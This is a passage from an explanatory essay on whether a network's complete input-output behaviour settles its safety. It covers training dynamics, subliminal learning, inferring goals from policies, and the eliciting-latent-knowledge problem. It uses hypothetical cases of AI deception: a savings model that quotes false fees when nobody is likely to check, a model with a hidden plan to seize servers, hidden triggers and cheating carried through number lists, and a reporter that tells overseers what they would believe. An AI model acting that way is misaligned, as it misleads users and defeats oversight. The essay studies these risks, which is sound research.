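Now suppose a developer wants the output for x = 1 to be 2 and trains both networks by gradient descent, the standard method. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, ½(output − 2)². Each step moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to how strongly the error depends on that weight. With a step size of 0.1, and an output that starts 1 short of the target, the first step goes like this:

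- In A, w rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The output is now 1.1.
- In B, a rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because a multiplies a hidden activation of 0.5. And b rises by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, because a doubles whatever b adds. The output is now 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435.

The same training has made the networks disagree on every input except zero, and no one could have predicted this from the input-output record they shared before training. The difference depends on the weights' starting values as well as their number. A third network built like B, but starting with a and b both equal to 1, would output 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 after the same training.

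With more steps of a suitable size, all three networks would reach 2, though at different speeds. Networks that start with the same outputs can also come to differ on inputs that weren't used in training. Suppose that networks C and D both output a fee of 1% for each of two funds that actually charge 2%. The input is x₁ = 1 for a question about the first fund and x₂ = 1 for the second. C uses one weight for both funds and outputs w(x₁ + x₂), while D uses a separate weight for each and outputs ux₁ + vx₂. Every weight starts at 1, so C and D agree on every input. The developer then trains both networks on the first fund until they output 2%. This raises C's only weight to 2, so C also gives the correct fee for the second fund. In D, u rises to 2 but v stays at 1, so D still gives 1% for the second fund, however long the training lasts.

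A single quantity accounts for all of these differences. After a small training step on input x, the output on another input x′ changes by roughly

step size × K(x′, x) × (target − output at x).

K(x′, x) is the sum, over all weights, of how strongly each weight affects the output at x′ times how strongly it affects the output at x. For x = x′ = 1, K is 1 in network A and 0.5² + 2² = 4.25 in network B. Between the two funds, K is 1 in C and 0 in D. The complete account determines the network's outputs but not K. K depends directly on activations. For example, B's hidden activation determined the size of the step for a.

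The same change is possible in large networks. Many of them use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling everything that feeds into such a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it changes K but leaves the network's output the same on every input. So for any such network, there are infinitely many others that give the same outputs but would respond differently to training. Some differences in weights don't have this effect. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights, but the two versions will still give the same outputs after the same training.

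### Two skulls

None of the weights in these examples came from training, so the examples leave open whether different methods of producing a network lead to such differences by themselves.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs a color. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture, which is its complete input-output table. Each hidden neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture.

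The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 images, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and an algorithm mutated the networks that generated them, changing weights and sometimes adding neurons. Nobody set a target. In one line of descent, the images became left-right symmetric early on, and a much later one looked like a skull.

To get a matching network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one in standard layers without changing its computation. They kept that layout, replaced the weights with fresh random ones, and ran 100,000 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the skull on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. They call the two pictures "effectively identical". The match is very close but not necessarily exact, because training reduces the error without guaranteeing that it reaches zero, and both networks also accept coordinates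 between the training pixels.

The two networks are very different internally. The evolved network has symmetric patterns in its early layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons show a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing is split among disconnected parts, just as network D stores the fee twice while network C stores it once, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect each other.

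They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the symmetry. In the trained network, the changes distorted the skull and almost always broke the symmetry. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the full set of sweeps is public. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

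Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly along combinations of neurons as opposed to single ones. Redrawing the activations along their main directions of variation revealed only slightly more order, and changing weights in random directions produced the same contrast as before. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes networks that compute the same outputs differently as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

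The sweeps changed one weight at a time, whereas training changes all the weights together to reduce an error, so it might find orderly changes that the sweeps missed. Kumar and colleagues argue that learning is easier when nearby settings of the weights preserve regularities such as symmetry. That is plausible, but testing it directly would require training both skull networks on a new picture and comparing the results. Picbreeder also favored networks that still produced appealing pictures after mutation, because visitors kept breeding from pictures whose offspring they liked.

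Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models may have fractured representations. They report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but always got ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as a sign that the model had separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has a single mechanism or just more patches for particular cases. The researchers don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured representations, and they leave open whether more data or a different architecture would prevent them. A complete record of GPT-3's inputs and outputs would include the errors with geese, so unlike the matched pictures, these errors aren't evidence about what such a record would leave out.

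### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from training data that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. The usual experiment starts with two copies of one model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves cats, for example. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They train the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, and then ask it to name its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

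The student's starting point strongly affects what it learns from the same data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two students on the same million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student that started from Meta's Llama named cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

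But Qwen and Llama already behave differently, so small networks that read handwritten digits give a cleaner comparison. These networks have ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs. The teacher learns the digits from labeled images, with no training on the extra outputs. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) that the student still learns to read digits much better than chance, but only if it started with the same random weights as the teacher. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

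Before training, neither kind of student could read digits, but their outputs weren't identical, because two random networks give different outputs. The arithmetic with A and B shows that networks with identical outputs can learn differently. The digit experiment shows how much a difference in starting weights can matter in practice, even when the networks do equally well on a test of the relevant skill.

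Li and colleagues explain the result with a version of the quantity K. Learning digits shifts the weights the teacher uses for all its outputs, so its extra outputs change too. Imitating those changes pushes a student with the same starting weights partly in the direction the teacher moved. If teacher and student each take one step, this push is guaranteed, to a first approximation, never to point away from better digit reading. The guarantee weakens over many steps, but the push still tends slightly toward better digit reading. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* found that it pointed that way on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

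In language models, the teacher's instruction has much the same effect as a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. On this account, the preference transfers poorly between models because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

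Experiments with noisy weights suggest that accidental connections in the weights shared by teacher and student carry much of the signal in the lists. The lists might also carry meaningful hints. For example, a model told to love cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations and weaken the transfer, but it strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

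Preferences for animals are harmless, but in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) also transferred skill at counting letters, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on tasks. They call this an existence proof and warn that the effect is sensitive to the exact setup.

### Counting training as an input

Someone who thinks behavior is enough can reasonably reply that training data is also an input to a network, so a complete account should include it. The original account gives an output f(x) for every input x. A larger one would give F(D, x), the output on x after training on data D. The larger accounts of networks A and B differ, because after one training step toward 2 at x = 1, A outputs 1.1 at that input and B outputs 1.435.

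Behaviorists also counted an animal's history of learning among the causes of its behavior, so this defense isn't arbitrary. Using a system is sharply distinct from training it only because developers normally keep a network's weights fixed while people use it. Any harm a retrained model does still comes through its outputs.

The larger account does settle what will happen after retraining, but D alone doesn't specify the result, which also depends on how the training is done. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on the same 25,800 number lists, generated by a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all the weights, the student named cat 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the student trained under the most restricted version named cat 87% of the time.

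Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of low-rank adaptation, and Blank and colleagues had concluded that it needed a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Feng and colleagues found that neither is necessary if there are enough different lists. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, reached the same conclusion for teachers whose bias came from a steering vector. With 500,000 lists, even the student whose weights could all change acquired a strong preference for cats.

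Students that match the training data equally well can still learn different behavior, depending on how they were trained. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and trained students to match its probabilities on number lists. Students trained with low-rank adaptation picked up the French answers, but students trained by updating all their weights did not, even though they matched the teacher's probabilities just as closely.

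So the larger account must be F(D, P, x), where P is the training procedure, including the algorithm, the step size and which weights may change. It covers a network and everything a developer might do to it. The original account doesn't determine this larger one, because A and B have the same original account but respond differently to training. Someone who has the weights can work out both accounts, but only because the weights contain more information than the inputs and outputs. Someone who had A's weights instead of B's would describe B's present behavior perfectly but wrongly predict the effect of training it.

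The larger account also comes close to containing the internals it was meant to replace. Suppose someone knows that a network has the form a·b·x and outputs 1 at x = 1, but doesn't know a or b. One row of the larger account says that after the training step above, the output is 1.435. Since

(a + 0.1b)(b + 0.1a) = 1.01ab + 0.1(a² + b²),

and ab = 1, it follows that a² + b² = 4.25. The weights must therefore be 2 and 0.5, in either order, or both negative. These remaining possibilities behave the same under any further gradient descent. For this network, then, a full record of how it responds to training reveals everything about its weights that training could ever make matter. One can say that such a record makes the internals redundant as fact, but it does so by encoding them.

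The full record is too large to write out. There are 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token examples, which gives about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ordered data sets of 10,000 examples, and filling in each row takes a training run. Developers therefore want to predict what training will do, and a network's internal representations can help. Blank and colleagues took steering vectors for 16 animals from Qwen and measured how well each induced a preference when added to the activations. This predicted fairly well which preferences a student would pick up from number lists (a correlation of 0.75). Frogs and rabbits scored zero, and neither preference transferred. But when Feng and colleagues used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation and tuned the step size, both preferences transferred strongly in the same model.

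## One complete policy, several possible goals

A network's present outputs don't determine how it would respond to retraining. They might not determine what it is trying to achieve either, even if nobody ever retrains it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a complete account of what an agent does never establishes what it wants without an assumption about how the agent turns wants into actions. For example, the savings model described earlier understates a fund's fees when a user seems unlikely to check. We would naturally say that it wants to sell the fund, but that conclusion depends on such an assumption.

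### A reward function and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system works out what a person wants from what the person does, so that it can pursue the same thing. Most methods assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips, but people's mistakes follow patterns. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. A program that allowed only for random slips would conclude that people with certain digits really value chocolate more.

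So the program must find two unknowns at once, a reward function and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann defined a reward function R as one that gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, which gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's intelligence, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assumed that the observer already knows π in full, which is the same as having the complete input-output account, and so has nothing left to learn by watching.

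For a small example, suppose that the savings model can face only two situations and take only two actions. It quotes the true fee if the user mentions an accountant and a false fee otherwise. Consider this reward function:

| R | True fee | False fee |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions an accountant | 1 | 0 |
| User mentions no accountant | 0 | 1 |

Three different agents would have the model's policy:

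- A maximizer of R takes the action worth 1 in each row, so it quotes the true fee to users with accountants and the false fee to the rest.
- A minimizer of −R sees the same table with −1 in place of each 1. It takes the action worth −1 in each row, and these are the same two actions.
- An indifferent agent has a reward of 0 everywhere and follows a fixed rule: quote the true fee if and only if the user mentions an accountant.

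In a more worrying alternative, the reward is 1 for the true fee and 0 for the false one in both situations, but the planner picks the better action when an accountant comes up and the worse one when none does. This agent wants to be honest but fails whenever nobody is likely to check. We often describe people this way, for instance when we say that someone who is always late wants to be on time.

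Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. The equation p(R) = π therefore gives no information about R if p can be any planner, just as xy = 12 gives almost no information about x if y can be any number. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems showing that no learning method works without assumptions.

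Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if one watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. But an agent that may be irrational in one environment may be irrational in all of them, so watching it in more environments doesn't help determine its goals.

Anyone who wants to serve the agent's goals can do badly because of this ambiguity. Suppose a helper must choose between two actions for someone, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, but can't tell which is which. If it picks one, it may lose her 2 compared with the better choice, which is the largest possible loss. If it flips a coin, it gets 0 on average and loses her 1. Armstrong and Mindermann took a general version of this from earlier work, which says that whatever the helper does, its loss under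 some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any given set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that writes out a description of a thing. They then asked whether this preference would select the true pair, and found that it would not. The idea of the proof is this:

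1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, whatever it is, and the shortest program that writes it out.
2. Add a few instructions that apply its planner to its reward function. The program now produces π.
3. Add a few more that turn π into a trivial pair. One such pair has zero reward and a planner that always returns π. Another has a maximizer and a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. A third has a minimizer and the negative of that reward.

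So the trivial pairs are all nearly as simple as the simplest pair. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 200, no trivial pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy.

A similar argument applies to opposite goals. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with that function's negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible whenever (p, R) is, and writing it takes only two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. Which pair gets the extra minus signs may depend only on convention, because AI researchers usually write about maximizing rewards and control engineers about minimizing costs.

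These proofs assume a programming language in which the added instructions are short. They show that the trivial pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the true pair is much more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured. They argued that a description of the true pair must include the size of every bias in every situation, and why those irrelevant digits seem to matter more for chocolate than for wine. They added that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that thousands of years of thought have produced no simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

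This part of the case is weaker, because a pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, especially if the agent works out what it wants and then pursues it. But even if the true pair were the shortest, its opposite and the trivial pairs would be only slightly longer.

The same argument doesn't undermine physics, because a physicist can change the starting conditions and keep the laws fixed. She could describe a ball's flight by putting the entire flight into the starting conditions and having the laws do nothing, but she can also throw the ball again at another speed and see the same laws act on different starting conditions. A complete account of an agent shows its planner acting on only one reward function, the one the agent has, and doesn't include what the agent would do if it wanted something else.

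People still judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They called these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example is the assumption that someone who throws away her cigarettes and buys more an hour later has lapsed rather than changed her mind. They hoped that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let them infer the rest.

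### Agents that take their goals as input

Some agents are told what goal to achieve, so a complete account of their inputs and outputs shows how they would act on each goal in each situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such an agent is good enough at achieving the goals, this account also contains an accurate model of its environment.

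They assumed an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can always see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent must also satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to n,

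chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds.

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. Richens and colleagues didn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or a particular architecture.

The method is to offer the agent choices and see which it takes. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this probability without touching the door. She tells the robot to push the door ten times and achieve either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings". Each option requires a different first move, which reveals the robot's choice. For r = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a competent robot chooses "more than six". For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most seven". The observer can infer from the switch at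 seven out of ten that the probability is about 0.7.

Longer goals give a better estimate. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001, so ten times the accuracy requires goals about a hundred times as long. With δ = 0.9, where the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the same accuracy requires goals about nine times as long as with δ = 0.1. The guarantee is of little use for rare events, because the error can be much larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from agents that are competent only at goals they must reach in their next step.

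They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem describes, as long as the agents did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below ½. An agent that needed to do only half as well as the best could toss a coin at every choice, and nobody could learn anything from its choices. Cifuentes also proved that choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough for agents that don't act at random.

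His extension to agents that can't fully see their surroundings is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It needs to know the probability only for that first move, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes pointed out that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that could observe nothing would be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

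Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two can be used to find the third. Their observer finds the environment from the policy and the goals, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't find the goal from the policy and the environment. The results are compatible because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at goals the observer already knows, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume neither competence nor a known goal. If the robot secretly wanted the door shut, its first moves might reflect that goal instead of the door's true probability. The observer can't establish competence from the policy alone either, so someone has to check the agent's success against the world.

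For agents that meet the bound, this result supports the view that internal representations are redundant as fact. Researchers often look for a network's model of the world in its activations, but here they could recover one from its outputs, without access to the weights. However, the recovered model describes the real environment, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. Richens and colleagues also note that the method may underestimate the knowledge of an agent that understands its environment but plans badly. In that case, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information off activations, might find knowledge that the agent's choices don't show.

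### Goals that change no output

Someone who thinks behavior is enough to judge safety can accept everything that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. If the maximizer of R, the minimizer of −R and the rule-follower quote the same fee to every user, each user loses the same amount of money whichever system sets the fee. A goal that doesn't change any output doesn't affect safety. On this view, the theorem doesn't reveal a hidden fact about which pair is real, and there may be no such fact.

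This reply seems correct for a fixed policy that someone knows in full, just as the model with a hidden plan to seize the company's servers was exactly as safe as the model without one.

The reply fails, however, when someone takes the reward function out of the pair and gives it to another agent, which is what inverse reinforcement learning is for. Suppose a man smokes every day. He may want to smoke, or he may want to quit and lack the willpower, and his policy is the same either way. A robot that accepts the first description will fetch his cigarettes, and one that accepts the second will hide them. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this use from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. Aligning an AI system with its users requires attributing preferences to them in order to satisfy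 those preferences, and good predictions aren't enough for that.

Goals also matter when the policy is only partly known. Suppose testers have seen the savings model give the true fee to users who mentioned accountants and a false one to everyone else, and a new user says her brother is a tax inspector. If the model wants to sell the fund without getting caught, it will probably give her the true fee. If it follows a rule about the word "accountant", it will give her the false one. Both hypotheses fit every reply the testers have seen but predict different replies to her, so attributing a goal to the model makes a prediction they can test. The trivial reward function, which gives 1 to whatever the model does, predicts nothing, because nobody can tell which reply it rewards without already knowing what the model will say. Craig's replacement for a scientific theory similarly has to take its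 contents from the theory it replaces.

Such predictions have limits even when the goal is known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that wants its patients to do well and has learned exactly how two treatments work on ordinary patients. Treatment A helps 60% of them and treatment B helps 40%. The AI must now treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about these new patients match all the earlier data: A would help 80% of them and B 20%, or A would help 40% and B 80%. An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients can't tell which beliefs it has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when such an observer can rule out a decision, which is easier if the new condition was already common among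 the earlier patients. Someone with a complete account would look up what the AI prescribes to people on the second drug.

Finally, goals matter when the policy is about to change. If a developer makes the savings model better at planning, a model whose goal is to sell the fund should get better at selling it, while one whose goal is to be honest, but which fails without an accountant, should become more honest. The two models' outputs are identical before the change, so here the goal seems to be a fact beyond the policy, and one that bears on safety.

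But calling the model a salesman is right only so far as it predicts the result of the change. The larger account described earlier, which covers every possible retraining, is also a policy, just for more situations, and every reward function would be compatible with it too. So a network's present policy doesn't settle how the network would change, but it isn't clear that its goal is a further fact beyond its policy and how it would change.

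### Looking for the goal inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that an agent's algorithm might reveal goals that its policy doesn't. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win.

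Each version of Alice has a short program. One calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants money.

A complete table of inputs and outputs would also distinguish these programs, because the money program's output changes with the cards and never with Bob's manner, while the love program's output does the reverse. In this example, reading the program saves the observer from watching more hands, but it doesn't reveal anything missing from the complete table.

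The case is harder when a single program has two readings. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that reading a program this way works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain or a neural network have no names. Suppose the love program names its variable x, x falls when Bob looks confident, and Alice calls when x is low. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she calls when she expects to lose, so she wants Bob to win. If x is the chance that Bob has the better hand, and it falls because Alice takes his confidence for bluffing, she calls when she expects to win, so she wants the money. The program and its outputs are the same on both readings.

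Evidence can help choose between them. If x has matched how often Alice won over thousands of hands, it is probably her estimate of winning. But this assumes that a variable stands for what it matches, and Alice might be wrong about Bob.

Experiments on a network's internals can also show how its planner acts on different reward functions, which the original input-output account does not. Suppose that one part of a network seems to score possible actions and another seems to pick the action with the highest score. Researchers could change the scores directly, as the physicist changes the speed of the ball, and see whether the network begins to pursue something else. If its choices changed in a sensible way, the researchers could reject the indifferent planner, which returns the same policy whatever the reward.

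The researchers would still have to assume that the scores represent what the network wants and not what it believes will happen. The experiment also wouldn't rule out the opposite goal, because one could call the scores costs and say the other part of the network is trying to do badly. To reject that, they must assume the network is reasonably good at getting what it wants. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one that most people would accept without noticing. And it helps only if the network has a part that scores actions. If there is no such part, the researchers can still describe the network as having a goal, but they would have to justify that description by how well it predicts the network's behavior.

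## Knowledge a model has but does not report

The argument that complete knowledge of behavior would be enough also assumes that people can judge a network's outputs. The savings model's false figure is easy to judge, because anyone can look up what the fund charges. But some outputs concern things that nobody can look up, so someone could have every answer a network would ever give and still not know which are true.

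### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave what has become the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault that contains a camera and a lot of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera's footage so far and a plan, which is a sequence of actions for the machinery. It predicts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out the plan. The system searches many plans for one whose predicted images people would approve of, and carries it out.

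Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a robber take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. The predicted images would look perfect, so people would approve the plan. Extra cameras would help, but the search might then find a plan that fakes the images from all of them.

But the predictor could hardly have gotten the images right without working out that a screen would be in front of the camera. In the everyday sense, it seems to know about the screen, although it outputs only a picture of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to add a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They point out that such questions are about the world, not the AI's aims, so the problem arises even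 if nothing in the system has a goal or lies.

### Two ways to answer the question

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, people watch what happens and answer the questions, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point is on the pedestal.
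- The human simulator takes the plan and the predicted images, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, because people chose cases in which they could tell what had happened. Training therefore can't favor either one for its accuracy. If the people make mistakes, the human simulator does better than the other reporter in training, because it copies those mistakes.

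Harder training cases don't solve the problem. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then answers the questions truthfully. The camera's software might have 100 flaws, and the operator exploits one that the observers didn't think of, so they conclude that all is well. A reporter that copies the observers gives a wrong answer, so training will correct it. But it could learn to copy a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would do perfectly in training and still miss a plan that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues think much the same could happen if the people had AI assistants.

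"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for any case, however unlikely, in which a training method fails. It says that training might well produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the translator's work, but it gives no argument that training would do so.

### A complete list of answers

Suppose the developer has a complete table of the reporter's inputs and outputs. In one row, the reporter answers that a certain plan will leave the diamond on the pedestal. If the reporter is a direct translator and the predictor is right, the diamond will be there. If the reporter is a human simulator, the answer shows only that people will think the diamond is there.

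The direct translator and the human simulator disagree about every plan that would fool people, so their complete input-output tables differ, unlike those of networks A and B, which were identical until someone retrained the networks. But the developer has only one reporter and its table. To tell which kind of reporter she has, she would need to know the truth about a plan that fools people, and she built the reporter because she had no other way to learn it.

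She could look for a pattern in the table instead. If people would see no difference between two plans, a human simulator must give the same answers about both, while a direct translator may say that the diamond is safe under one and gone under the other. According to *ELK prize results*, some of the 197 proposals submitted to the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would have rewarded reporters whose answers vary in this way. The center replied that a reporter could use the predictor's activations to pick at random one of the situations that a person would consider possible, then answer as if it were the real one. Its answers would vary but give no information about where the diamond is.

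The argument for behavior holds that facts about a system matter because of the harm its outputs do. That harm depends on facts about the world as well as on the outputs, since a false "yes" does harm only because it is false. A defender of the argument can fairly object that nobody claimed a complete account of a network would include the location of a diamond. But judging the harm still requires knowing where the diamond is, and in the vault example, the predictor's activations may be the most practical place to find out.

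### Whether knowledge has to show in actions

A stronger reply is that knowledge a system uses must affect its outputs somewhere. Christiano and colleagues' own informal criteria for knowledge support this. They say that in a clear case of a model knowing where the diamond is, some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond and improves its performance by doing so. If that is right, some of the predictor's outputs must depend on where the diamond is. The observer who learned from a robot's choices how often a door opens relied on a similar idea.

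The reply works for simple thefts. We can extend the plan that leaves a screen in front of the camera by adding an action that moves the screen aside. If the predictor represents the diamond as gone, it will predict images of an empty pedestal. A complete account of the predictor's inputs and outputs includes this longer plan, so anyone who looks it up will discover the theft without examining any activations.

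For more sophisticated thefts, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several ways to bring such knowledge into the open and explains how each could fail:

- People could hide extra sensors, which the predictor never has to predict, and consult them when they label the training cases. But the reporter might work out what all the sensors will show and then answer as a person who had seen all of them would.
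- They could train the predictor to give the reading of any sensor they describe, including sensors that don't exist. But all its training examples would come from sensors that did exist. When it gets a description of one that doesn't, it might predict whatever usually follows when someone has put false entries in the data.
- They could have another AI design an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine to look for the diamond. But the robber's plan may also have altered the instruments they would use. The experiment might also do some tampering of its own, which would make a perfectly safe vault look suspicious.

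One could try to fix the last problem by counting steps, because exposing a theft should take fewer steps than faking the evidence for one, but this can fail when there has been a lot of tampering. Suppose it takes N steps to expose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps to carry out. Tampering that took 200 steps takes only 10 to expose, while tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300. In the second case it would be quicker to fake the evidence with 200 steps of fresh tampering, so the vault with the most tampering would look the safest by this test.

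In the center's most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies that pass almost any test. If someone cracks an egg, the machines make the right sound and quickly build a yolk. The predicted images would look normal whatever people did next. But it is also doubtful that the predictor would still know where the real diamond is. Once no future image depends on the diamond, tracking it doesn't improve any prediction, so a predictor that has learned only to predict images might stop tracking it. In that case, nobody could find the diamond's location in the predictor's activations either.

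Most of the difficulty lies in cases between the screen and the tiny machines. In these cases, the predictor's complete table of inputs and outputs contains rows that would expose the theft, but those rows involve plans that people can't follow or images that they can't interpret. The activations may then add no information to the table and still be the only evidence that anyone can use.

The center later tried an approach that needs no translation into human terms. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted images show a diamond, then checking whether the same reason holds for a new plan. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the idea with a test for prime numbers that goes back to Fermat. If n is prime and doesn't divide the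 whole number a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. So 561 and the prime 563 both pass, but for different reasons, just as a camera may show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. Factoring 561 settles the matter, but there may be no such check for the vault, so the center hopes to tell the reasons apart by how the predictor arrives at its images.

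### Measuring hidden knowledge

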